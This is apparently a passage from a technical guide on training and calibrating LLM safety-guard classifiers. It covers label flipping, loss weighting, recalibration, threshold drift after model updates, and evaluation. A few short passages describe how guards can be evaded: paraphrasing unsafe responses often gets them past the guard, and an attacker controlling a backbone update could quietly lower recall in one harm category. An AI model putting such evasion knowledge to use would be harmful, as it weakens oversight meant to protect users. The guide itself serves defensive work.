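Suppose a developer multiplies the loss by $w_1$ for examples labelled "unsafe" and by $w_0$ for those labelled "safe". The average gradient is zero when $w_1\eta(1-p) = w_0(1-\eta)p$. Rearranging this and taking logarithms gives

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \ln\frac{\eta}{1-\eta} + \ln\frac{w_1}{w_0}.$$

The left side is the logit. With a weight ratio of 3, every logit rises by ln 3, or about 1.10. An input with a true unsafe rate of 0.25 has odds of 1 to 3. The weights triple those odds to 1 to 1, so the input scores 0.5.

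Because every logit moves by the same amount, the order of the inputs stays the same. The developer can subtract ln 3 from each logit or, writing w for the ratio, convert the scores directly:

$$\eta = \frac{p}{p+w(1-p)}.$$

Developers can instead leave the scores alone and move the threshold, which works just as well. A developer who trained with a ratio of 3 would set the threshold at 0.75 to flag the inputs that most annotators would call unsafe.

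*Calibrating for Class Weights by Modeling Machine Learning* (Caplin, Martin and Marx, 2022) tested the formula on 112,120 chest X-rays, of which fewer than 2% were labelled as showing pneumonia. The networks were trained with weight ratios of 1, 9 and 99. Their scores matched the real frequencies at a ratio of 1 and moved further from them as the ratio grew, but the formula brought them close again. Each score was an average over several networks, and averaging tends to improve calibration by itself, so a single guard might follow the formula less closely.

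The effects of very large weights are harder to predict. In *Odds-Shift Slippage in One-vs-Rest Rankers*, Goto (2026) trained models to rank 24 bank products for each customer, with product weights ranging from 78 to over 8 million. For boosted decision trees, the expected shift explained only 23% of the resulting loss in ranking quality. About 17% of the scores had risen to exactly 1, and no formula can put tied scores back in order. For a neural network trained on the same data, the expected shift explained 98% of the loss. Guards usually need much smaller weights, so the formula is more likely to work for them. It could also fail after very long training. Byrd and Lipton found that weights eventually stop having a clear effect, and the formula would then subtract a shift that was no longer there.

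Goto also shows how weights can change the order of the scores when a guard scores several categories of harm, each with its own weight. Suppose the true probabilities are 0.5 that a prompt is violent and 0.3 that it concerns self-harm. With weight ratios of 2 and 10, the scores become 0.67 and 0.81, so the guard wrongly reports self-harm as the main category. Converting each score back to a probability using its category's weight ratio fixes this.

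### Focal loss also squeezes the scores

Let g(q) be the pull of focal loss on the logit, $(1-q)^{\gamma}(1-q-\gamma q\log q)$, for a label with probability q. The average pull is zero when η g(p) = (1 − η) g(1 − p), so

$$\eta = \frac{g(1-p)}{g(p)+g(1-p)}.$$

For γ = 2, the ideal scores are:

| True unsafe rate (η) | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal score | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.80 |

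The pattern below 0.5 is the mirror image. Focal loss keeps the scores in the same order but pulls them toward 0.5 much more than 5% flips do. Those flips would move a score of 0.91 only to 0.87. Focal loss's stronger pull may help an overconfident classifier, but it would make a well-calibrated one badly underconfident.

Few measurements exist for guards. In *Baszta*, the version with category weights had worse calibration, but both versions used focal loss, so comparing them doesn't measure the effect of focal loss itself.

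### Extra weight on errors can reverse the order

Error-type weights can reverse the order of two disputed prompts, as the example with 45% and 55% "unsafe" labels showed, so such prompts should keep their ordinary weight. The reversal can happen even when missed harms and false alarms get the same weight. Suppose a first model scores every input at exactly its true unsafe rate, and the developer triples the weight of every training example the model got wrong.

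For a prompt with η = 0.4 that appears many times in the data, the copies labelled "unsafe" count as errors. Tripling their weight raises the odds of "unsafe" from 2:3 to 2:1, so the score becomes 0.67. For a prompt with η = 0.6, the "safe" copies are the errors, and the score falls to 0.33. The full pattern is:

| True unsafe rate (η) | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
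| Score after re-weighting | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.75 |

As η increases, the score rises, drops sharply at η = 0.5, and then rises again. No single formula can recover η from the score, because most scores correspond to two values of η. For example, inputs with η = 0.40 and inputs with η = 0.86 both score 0.67. Recalibration can replace that score with the average η of the two groups, which is calibrated but still doesn't separate them. Only scores below 0.25 or above 0.75 correspond to a single value of η.

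The example assumes that the model can score the two kinds of prompt independently. A single linear layer often couldn't, and would probably pull their scores closer together instead. The example also assumes that the labels are truly mixed. In real training data, most disputed prompts appear only once, so a reversal would show up across groups of similar prompts, and memorisation might hide it on the training set.

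The weights in the example also stay fixed after the first model. Suppose the developer recalculates them from the second model's errors and trains a third. The second model scores the prompt with η = 0.4 at 0.67, so its "safe" copies now count as errors, and the third model scores it at 0.18. A fourth model trained the same way returns it to 0.67. The prompt with η = 0.6 alternates between 0.33 and 0.82. The third model and every second model after it rank the two prompts correctly, but their scores are too extreme.

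Updating the weights at every training step instead brings the scores of all inputs with η between 0.25 and 0.75 close to 0.5, where the guard can't rank them. Whenever a score crosses 0.5, the extra weight moves to the other label and pushes the score back.

### Held-out data that resembles real traffic

To correct a trained guard's scores, the developer first needs labelled data that was not used in training. This data should have no deliberately flipped labels or training weights, and its mix of inputs should match real traffic.

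When harm is rare, a test set with the same mix as real traffic must be large to include enough unsafe requests. If one request in a thousand is unsafe, a random sample of 10,000 contains about ten unsafe requests. A developer can instead collect a more balanced set and adjust for the difference. *Interpretable Probability Estimation with LLMs via Shapley Reconstruction* (2026) uses a standard adjustment. If a share π of real inputs is positive but the test set has a share $\hat\pi$, each positive example gets a weight of $\pi/\hat\pi$ and each negative one a weight of $(1-\pi)/(1-\hat\pi)$. For a guard whose traffic is 1% unsafe and whose test set is half unsafe, the weights are 0.02 for unsafe requests and 1.98 for safe ones.

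Skipping this step can make the scores misleading. Suppose 90% of the inputs that score 0.9 in the balanced set are unsafe. If only 1% of traffic is unsafe, about 8% of the traffic inputs with that score would be unsafe. The adjustment assumes that the unsafe prompts in the test set resemble those in real traffic, which is doubtful if most of the unsafe test prompts come from public benchmarks.

Majority votes also distort scores. If 60% of annotators would call each prompt in a group unsafe, nearly all the prompts get the majority label "unsafe", and a correction based on those labels would push their scores from 0.6 towards 1. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) notes that the standard methods assume a single correct label for each input, and instead fits its correction to the spread of annotators' answers. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) reports calibration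 gaps when it compares image classifiers with the answers of about 51 people per image. Developers of guards will rarely have that many annotators, but even three individual votes per prompt carry more information than the majority label alone.

### Temperature, Platt and isotonic scaling

The next step is to fit a correction on the held-out data. Temperature scaling has one adjustable number, T. Platt scaling has two, a and b, and replaces the logit z with az + b. Isotonic regression can fit any step function that never falls as the score rises.

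| Method | Undoes symmetric flips | Undoes class weights | Repairs a reversed order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | Roughly | No | No |
| Platt scaling | Roughly | Yes | No |
| Isotonic regression | Yes, with enough data | Yes, with enough data | No |

As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) explains, temperature scaling is Platt scaling with b fixed at 0. It leaves a score of 0.5 unchanged, so it can't undo a shift. Platt scaling undoes class weights exactly with a = 1 and b = −ln w. Neither method fully undoes flips, because flips squeeze extreme scores the most. With 5% flips, T must be 0.83 to recover a true unsafe rate of 0.9, but 0.60 to recover 0.99.

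A developer who knows the flip rate or the weights can apply the exact formula first. Fitting a correction afterwards is still worthwhile, because the guard may be overconfident for other reasons.

A single temperature is often enough when the error has a simple shape. It cut the ECE of Na's response guard from 4.3% to 1.5%. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) mentions reductions of 85–95% in earlier work on images of cervical cells. The much smaller gains in the calibration study of guards may be due to the choice of data, since the study used one temperature from XSTest for every benchmark.

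Isotonic regression can correct more complicated errors, but it needs more examples and gives ranges of different scores the same value. In the bank-product test, Goto fitted a separate curve for each product. This raised the weighted trees from 0.117 to 0.784 on a ranking measure where 1 is perfect, nearly matching the 0.808 of the trees trained without weights.

A rare category may have no positive examples in the held-out data, so there is nothing to fit a correction to. Some software might then use the raw score, and a score inflated by a large training weight would outrank every corrected category. Goto avoids this by using the category's overall frequency as its score.

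Better calibration doesn't improve ranking. *Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (2026) tested a system that sends inputs to a simpler model when it is safe to do so. On average across 35 datasets, temperature scaling reduced ECE from 0.215 to 0.077 in one setting, but the share of inputs the system could send to the simpler model stayed at 24.3%.

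### Setting the threshold

A guard that only blocks or passes inputs doesn't need calibrated scores. Temperature scaling and Platt scaling with a positive slope a both keep the scores in the same order, so neither changes the recall achievable at a given false-positive rate. Calibration matters when people read the scores, when the developer sets the threshold from the relative harm of false positives and false negatives, or when a system compares scores across categories.

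Either way, the developer should choose the threshold after the correction. To fix the false-positive rate at 1%, the developer needs a large set of safe prompts from real traffic. With 1,000 of them, the threshold is near the tenth-highest score, and the true false-positive rate could easily be anywhere from 0.5% to 1.7%. With 5,000, the range narrows to about 0.7% to 1.3%.

The reasoning guard that Na tested produced too few intermediate scores for this. It gave 99.8% of inputs a score of practically 0 or 1, and it kept only about a tenth of its recall at a false-positive rate of 1%.

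### Checking again after an update

A threshold can go out of date even if the classifier doesn't change. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, studied linear probes, which read a language model's internal activations. They set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of benign prompts, then replaced the language model with a later public version without changing the probe. The false-positive rate at least doubled in 10 of 18 tests and fell by more than half in one.

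The largest increase came from replacing the base version of Mistral-7B with the instruction-tuned version, which raised the false-positive rate from 1.0% to 15.1% and recall from 40% to 79%. Updating the instruction-tuned version from v0.1 to v0.2 moved recall in the dangerous direction, from 74% to 37%. AUC, which measures only ranking, fell by less than 0.006 in both cases, so a developer who checked only AUC would have missed the failures.

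Suppose, for example, that the logits of benign prompts form a bell curve with a mean of −5 and a standard deviation of 2. A threshold of −0.35 then flags 1% of them. If an update moves the mean to −4 and the standard deviation to 2.2, the same threshold flags almost 5%. If the logits of harmful prompts move up by a similar amount, the ranking hardly changes.

A developer can detect most such failures without labelling anything new. Shire and Kim kept the benign prompts used to set the threshold, rescored them after the update, and estimated the new false-positive rate from the mean and spread of the scores. Over 156 combinations of update, dataset and layer, this method detected 92% of the cases where the rate had doubled or halved, and correctly flagged no problem in 90% of the rest. Counting the stored prompts above the threshold worked about as well, but a rule based on the AUC detected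 only 2% of the failures.

Setting the threshold again on the stored prompts brought the average false-positive rate to within a few per cent of its target, but did not always restore recall. In the Mistral-7B case with the largest increase, recall was 40% before the update and 35% after the threshold was set again.

The stored prompts must also contain no harmful ones. When the researchers put ten high-scoring harmful prompts into a set of 1,000, the new threshold rose so far that the probes flagged less than 2% of harmful prompts. Benign prompts can't reveal a loss of recall in one category of harm, so an attacker who controlled the update could cause one without triggering either the AUC rule or the check on benign scores. A small set of labelled harmful prompts, with 47 to 99 in each category, exposed the attack.

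Guards that run as separate models still judge the main model's responses, even though they don't read its activations. In the calibration study, Liu and colleagues found that WildGuard's ECE on responses to jailbreak prompts varied from 9% to 37%, depending on which model wrote them. A developer should therefore repeat the calibration check when the main model changes, and set the threshold again whenever the guard is retrained with different flips or weights.

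## Using both techniques together and testing whether they worked

Any rule that finds errors by comparing a classifier's predictions with the labels will treat a deliberately flipped label as a persistent error. If the classifier has learned that a prompt is safe but the label has been flipped to "unsafe", the rule counts the prediction as a missed harm. If a developer flips labels and then adds weight to errors, much of that weight goes to the flipped examples.

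### How weights amplify flips

Suppose a developer has 100,000 correctly labelled examples, flips 2% of the labels once, and keeps them flipped. A model predicts the true class 95% of the time. The developer then gives a weight of 4 to every example where the model's prediction differs from the label after flipping.

| | Examples | Model disagrees with the label | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
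| Original label | 98,000 | 4,900 | 112,700 |
| Flipped label | 2,000 | 1,900 | 7,700 |
| Total | 100,000 | 6,800 | 120,400 |

Flipped examples now carry 6.4% of the total weight instead of 2%. For a flip rate ε, an accuracy a and a weight k on errors, their share is

$$\frac{\varepsilon\,[1+(k-1)a]}{\varepsilon\,[1+(k-1)a] + (1-\varepsilon)\,[1+(k-1)(1-a)]}.$$

A more accurate model makes the problem slightly worse. At 99% accuracy the share is 7.3%, because the model's predictions differ from nearly every flipped label and are rarely wrong.

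Flipped labels can do more damage when examples are weighted by error type, because the flips are concentrated in one type of error. If 20,000 of the examples are unsafe, the flips label 1,600 safe prompts as unsafe and 400 unsafe prompts as safe. The model then appears to miss 2,500 harms, but 1,520 of these (61%) are safe prompts with flipped labels, compared with 9% of its apparent false alarms that are flips. Extra weight on missed harms would therefore mostly teach the classifier to flag safe prompts.

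Focal loss has the same problem even with fresh flips, because it compares the score with the example's current label. With 2% flips, a plainly unsafe prompt would settle at a score of 0.98 under cross-entropy, but at about 0.8 under focal loss with γ = 2.

Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues (2024) measured the damage in *Label Noise Robustness for Domain-Agnostic Fair Corrections via Nearest Neighbors Label Spreading*. They used random flips to imitate accidental label errors and retrained the last layer of existing classifiers with methods that focus on misclassified examples, including RAD, which gives those examples extra weight, and SELF, which trains only on those with the highest loss. The table shows percentage accuracy on the group of test examples each classifier handled worst. Waterbirds contains photos of birds, some against an unusual background, and CivilComments contains toxic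 and civil online comments.

| Dataset and method | No flips | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, RAD | 91.2 | 79.3 | 50.7 | 19.5 |
| Waterbirds, SELF | 92.8 | 7.6 | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| Waterbirds, RAD after label cleaning | 90.9 | 90.7 | 89.9 | 86.9 |
| CivilComments, RAD | 81.0 | 79.3 | 77.5 | 54.4 |
| CivilComments, RAD after label cleaning | 81.0 | 81.2 | 80.7 | 78.6 |

The cleaning step replaced each label with the majority label of the most similar examples. Its success shows that the flips caused most of the losses. Stromberg and colleagues explain that a loss function designed to resist wrong labels would not have helped, because a robust model's predictions still differ from the flipped labels, so those examples still count as errors.

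Retraining a whole network can fail just as badly. *Just Train Twice* (2021) describes a method that trains a model, gives extra weight to its errors and trains again. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (Jo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that the method's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 84.6% to 56.5% when 10% of the labels were flipped, and to 6.0% when 20% were flipped.

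All these flip rates are far higher than the 1 or 2% a developer might choose. On the comments, which most resemble safety text, RAD lost less than 2 points at a 10% flip rate. A low flip rate may therefore do little harm in a guard, but these experiments did not test a guard.

### Keeping flips and weights apart

The simplest remedy is to store the original labels and count errors against those. In the worked example, this and three other rules give:

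| Rule | Share of weight on flipped labels |
|---|---|
| Count errors against the altered labels | 6.4% |
| The same, with weights capped at 2 | 3.7% |
| Count errors against the original labels | 2.0% |
| Count errors against the altered labels, but give flipped examples a weight of 1 | 1.7% |

The cap is the weakest remedy for flips, though it is still useful against accidental label errors.

Redrawing the flips each epoch helps because few of the errors persist. At a 2% flip rate over four epochs, only about 230 of 100,000 examples are flipped two or more times, whereas fixed flips would leave the same 2,000 examples mislabeled in every epoch. The developer should still calculate the weights from earlier predictions, not from the current mini-batch.

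It is safer still to flip labels only on disputed prompts and re-weight only confirmed errors. If no prompt gets both, the weights can't amplify the flips.

### A full training run

A run that combines the techniques could go as follows:

1. Set aside validation, calibration and test data, keeping all versions of a prompt together.
2. Score every training example with a model that did not train on it, and have reviewers check the hard ones.
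3. Correct the wrong labels. Put disputed prompts on a flip list and confirmed persistent errors on a weight list.
4. Calculate the weights from the stored labels and the scores in step 2, then cap and normalise them. Keep them fixed during training.
5. Train for one epoch with the weights but without flips.
6. From the second epoch, add fresh flips to the disputed prompts.
7. Choose the best epoch by recall at a fixed false-positive rate on validation data with unaltered labels.
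8. Recalibrate the scores and set the threshold.

No published experiment establishes the best settings for a guard, so these starting values are only choices to test:

| Setting | Start with | Also try | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip rate, disputed prompts | 5% | 2%, 10% | Limits the score to about 0.95; at 2% the limit is 0.98, which changes little |
| Flip rate, other prompts | 0 | 1% | Protects harms that appear only once |
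| Weight, persistent missed harms | 3 | 2, 4 | Large enough to matter in a short run |
| Weight, persistent false alarms | 1.5 | 1, 3 | Reflects a lower cost; should match the developer's own costs |
| Cap on weights | 5 | 2, 3, 10 | Limits the effect of label errors that reviewers missed |
| Epochs | 3 | 2, 5 | Fresh flips need several passes to average out |
| Learning rate and batch size | As in plain training | – | Keeps the comparison fair |

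The caps are the values that Jo and colleagues tried on CivilComments. They went up to 20 on two image datasets.

Many safety classifiers are trained too briefly for this schedule. Ming and colleagues, for example, trained theirs for one and a half epochs. In runs that short, label smoothing should replace the label flips.

Trying every combination of settings would take a lot of compute, but a developer can screen them on part of the data. When Na trained LeanGuard on a quarter of the training set, its average F1 was only 1.5 points lower. Testing settings on rare harms requires the full dataset, because a quarter of it may contain no examples of them.

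### The two-by-two comparison

To find out what each technique contributes, the developer trains four versions of the guard on the same data. Here are invented results for recall, in per cent, at a false-positive rate of 1%:

| | No weights | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| No flips | 80.0 | 82.0 |
| Flips | 80.4 | 81.2 |

Flipping labels raises the plain guard's score by 0.4 points but lowers the weighted guard's score by 0.8 points. The interaction is the difference between these effects, −0.8 − 0.4 = −1.2 points. A developer who compared only the plain guard with the combined one would see a gain of 1.2 points and might keep the flips, although weighting alone does better.

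Four further baselines rule out simpler explanations:

- **Label smoothing** with the same average targets, on the same prompts. If it matches the flips, the random draws add nothing.
- **A moved threshold** on the plain guard. If this gives the same balance of missed harms and false alarms, the weights were unnecessary.
- **Class weights** without extra weight on errors. *Just Train Twice* notes that simply balancing the labels on CivilComments did about as well as a method that needs to know each example's group.
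- **Shuffled weights**, which assign the same set of weights at random among examples with the same label. If they work as well, it did not matter which examples were hard.

Each version needs the same number of training steps and the same amount of tuning. With LeanGuard's spread of 0.26 F1 points between runs, the best of twelve equally good settings will look about 0.4 points better than average by luck. A fresh test set, used once at the end, removes this advantage.

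The test labels also need checking. Reviewers who can't see the guards' verdicts should first relabel the prompts on which the versions disagree, because the others barely affect the comparison. If two versions disagree on 2.5% of 8,000 prompts, there are only 200 to review. Reviewers should also relabel the "safe" prompts with the highest scores, because these determine the threshold. With 5,000 safe prompts and a false-positive rate of 1%, 50 score above the threshold. If 20 of those are actually unsafe, the true rate is about 0.6%. A random sample of the remaining prompts would show roughly how many errors are left.

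### What to measure

The main measure should be recall at a fixed false-positive rate, because guards with similar F1 scores can differ greatly in that recall. LeanGuard's average F1 was less than a point above the smallest GuardReasoner model's, but at a 1% false-positive rate LeanGuard caught 44.8% of harmful inputs and the GuardReasoner model caught 10.1%.

Measuring recall for each category of harm shows whether flipping labels has stopped the classifier from detecting a rare one. With ten categories and the usual 5% significance level, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will appear to change by luck, so the developer should decide in advance which categories matter most.

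An evaluation should measure calibration error both before and after recalibration. The first measurement mostly reflects the shifts that label flipping and re-weighting are known to cause. Any differences between versions of the classifier that remain after each has been recalibrated in the same way are more informative.

To test a classifier on unseen attacks, the developer should keep a whole attack technique out of training, because new examples of a familiar technique are a much easier test. After Ming and colleagues trained their guard on requests rewritten in classical Chinese, its F1 score on a separately produced set of such requests rose from 74.8 to 94.0. But its F1 on requests disguised with mathematical symbols stayed below 70 through five updates that did not cover that technique. Training on the technique raised it to 97.0.

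If a guard has memorised borderline prompts from its training set, it will give their recorded labels higher probabilities than it gives the labels of similar prompts it has not seen. To measure this gap, the developer can randomly split 1,000 disputed prompts in half, include only one half in the training set, and compare the average probability that the guard gives to the recorded labels in each half. If the average is 0.93 for the half used in training and 0.55 for the other, the guard has memorised much of the first half. Flipping labels should narrow the gap, and extra weight on these prompts would widen it.

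Flipping labels also narrows the gap simply by compressing the range of the scores. A fairer measure is the AUC for telling the two halves apart by those probabilities, calculated separately for prompts labelled "safe" and "unsafe". An AUC of 0.5 means no detectable memorisation.

### Stability under paraphrase

A guard that has learned what makes a text harmful should give the same verdict on a reworded version of that text. Pinneri and Louizos tested this on six guards, using responses based on ToxiGen, a dataset about hate speech. A small language model paraphrased each response, then removed the paraphrases it judged to have a different meaning. The guards scored the remaining paraphrases.

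The study's main measure is the share of responses for which at least one paraphrase gets the opposite verdict. Pinneri and Louizos call this the "label flip rate", but it has nothing to do with flipping training labels. They calculated it separately for responses that the guard originally scored as clearly unsafe (0.75 or higher), unclear, or clearly safe (0.25 or lower). The figures are percentages:

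| Guard | Clearly unsafe | Unclear | Clearly safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 50.0 | 83.3 | 0.25 |
| Llama Guard 3, 1B | 75.0 | 76.9 | 0.80 |
| Granite Guardian 3.1, 8B | 60.0 | 23.6 | 0.06 |
| Granite Guardian 3.1, 2B | 35.7 | 48.6 | 0.77 |
| ShieldGemma, 9B | 38.9 | 50.0 | 0.58 |
| ShieldGemma, 2B | 53.1 | 51.4 | 0.49 |

Rewording a clearly unsafe response often got it past the guard, while rewording a clearly safe one almost never caused a false alarm. The exact rates for unsafe responses are uncertain, because round figures such as 50%, 60% and 75% suggest that they came from small groups.

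Some paraphrases also changed the meaning. For example, one guard scored "Don't let anyone in." at 0.79 and "Prevent any unauthorized access." at 0.10. The second sentence allows authorised people in, so a lower score may be reasonable. Of the pairs that the judging model accepted on a standard test of sentence similarity, people had rated only 64% as close matches. A developer should have people check the paraphrases, at least where the verdict changes.

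Pinneri and Louizos then trained the guards to give all versions of a response the same score. When the target was the average score, verdicts became more stable but accuracy on BeaverTails fell, because the guards drifted towards calling everything safe. A more cautious target, which stayed close to the less safe majority when a few paraphrases looked much safer than the rest, worked better. It reduced the large Llama Guard's rate of changed verdicts from 44.5% to 24.7%, averaged over the three groups, and raised its accuracy from 72.5% to 74.5%.

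The benefit only partly extended to unfamiliar styles, such as legal language and pirate talk. All six guards became more stable on clearly unsafe responses, but three became less stable on clearly safe ones.

The same measure can show whether flips or weights have made a guard more robust, with three precautions:

- Every response needs the same number of paraphrases. If each has an independent 5% chance of changing the verdict, five paraphrases give a rate of 23% and ten give 40%.
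- The groups should stay the same for every version of the guard, for example by using the plain guard's scores. Temperature scaling cut ShieldGemma's rate in the unclear group from 50% to 3% without changing a single verdict, because it moved responses between groups. Flips and weights move scores too.
- Stability means little without recall, since a guard that passes everything is perfectly stable.

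### How large the test must be

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard formulas. If a guard catches 90% of n unsafe examples, the 95% interval is

$$0.90 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.90 \times 0.10}{n}}.$$

The margin of error is ±1.9 points with 1,000 examples and ±5.9 points with 100, which may be all that one category has. A gain of half a point would be too small to detect in either case.

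A paired test compares two guards prompt by prompt, so prompts that both catch or both miss add no noise. If the guards disagree on a share q of the unsafe examples and their recall differs by d, the standard error of the difference is $\sqrt{(q-d^2)/n}$. This table shows how many unsafe examples a test needs for an 80% chance of detecting a gain over 90% recall, at the 5% significance level:

| Gain in recall | Separate test set for each guard | Paired, guards disagree on 5% | Paired, guards disagree on 2.5% |
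|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 55,000 each | 15,700 | 7,800 |
| 1 point | 13,500 each | 3,900 | 2,000 |
| 2 points | 3,200 each | 970 | 480 |

These figures assume fixed thresholds. Uncertainty about the false-positive rate adds to the error, so the test also needs many safe prompts.

Guards that write out their reasoning add another source of noise because their verdicts can vary between samples. In one of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, averaging ten answers per question instead of using one reduces the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) also finds that combining pairing with averaging can reveal differences several times smaller.

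Paraphrases don't count as independent examples. Suppose a test has 200 unsafe prompts with five versions each. If the guard's results on versions of the same prompt have a correlation of 0.5, the 1,000 texts give only about as much information as 333 independent ones, and the confidence interval is ±3.2 points instead of ±1.9. Miller found that on a reading test with many questions per passage, the correct standard error was three times the naive one. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) accounts for this by resampling whole questions with all their paraphrases, and the same method works for guards.

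More test data can't remove the variation between training runs. If the standard deviation is 0.26 F1 points, as it is for LeanGuard, three runs of each version give a 95% interval of about ±0.6 points for the difference between two versions. Five runs give ±0.4. The interaction depends on all four versions, so its interval is wider, at ±0.5 with five runs of each. Recall at a strict false-positive rate may vary more than F1, so a developer should measure its spread on a few plain runs before deciding how many runs to do for each version.

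### Warning signs

| Warning sign | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Flipped examples have a higher average weight than others | The weighting rule uses the altered labels | Recalculate the weights from the original labels |
| Tuning keeps choosing nearly equal weights, as happened with one method that Jo and colleagues tested on noisy CivilComments labels | Many of the apparent errors are wrong labels | Review a sample of the errors; if the labels are right, drop the weights |
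| F1 rises but recall at a fixed false-positive rate does not | The scores have moved relative to the threshold | Use the plain guard and move its threshold |
| Plainly unsafe prompts score well below the limit set by the flip rate | Focal loss or another weight is amplifying the flips | Calculate the weight from the original label, or use cross-entropy |
| Recall falls in a rare category | Flips have hidden its few examples | Stop flipping labels in that category and add more examples |
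| The gap between trained and held-out borderline prompts widens | Disputed prompts are getting extra weight | Remove the weight and train on the share of "unsafe" votes |
| Known attacks improve but an unseen technique gets worse | The guard has learned the wording of the weighted examples | Lower the weights and add varied paraphrases |
| Verdicts become more stable under paraphrase but recall falls | The guard is calling more inputs safe | Compare recall at the same false-positive rate, and reject the change if it is still lower |
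| The best version changes from one seed to the next | The differences are smaller than the noise | Run more seeds, or keep the simplest version |
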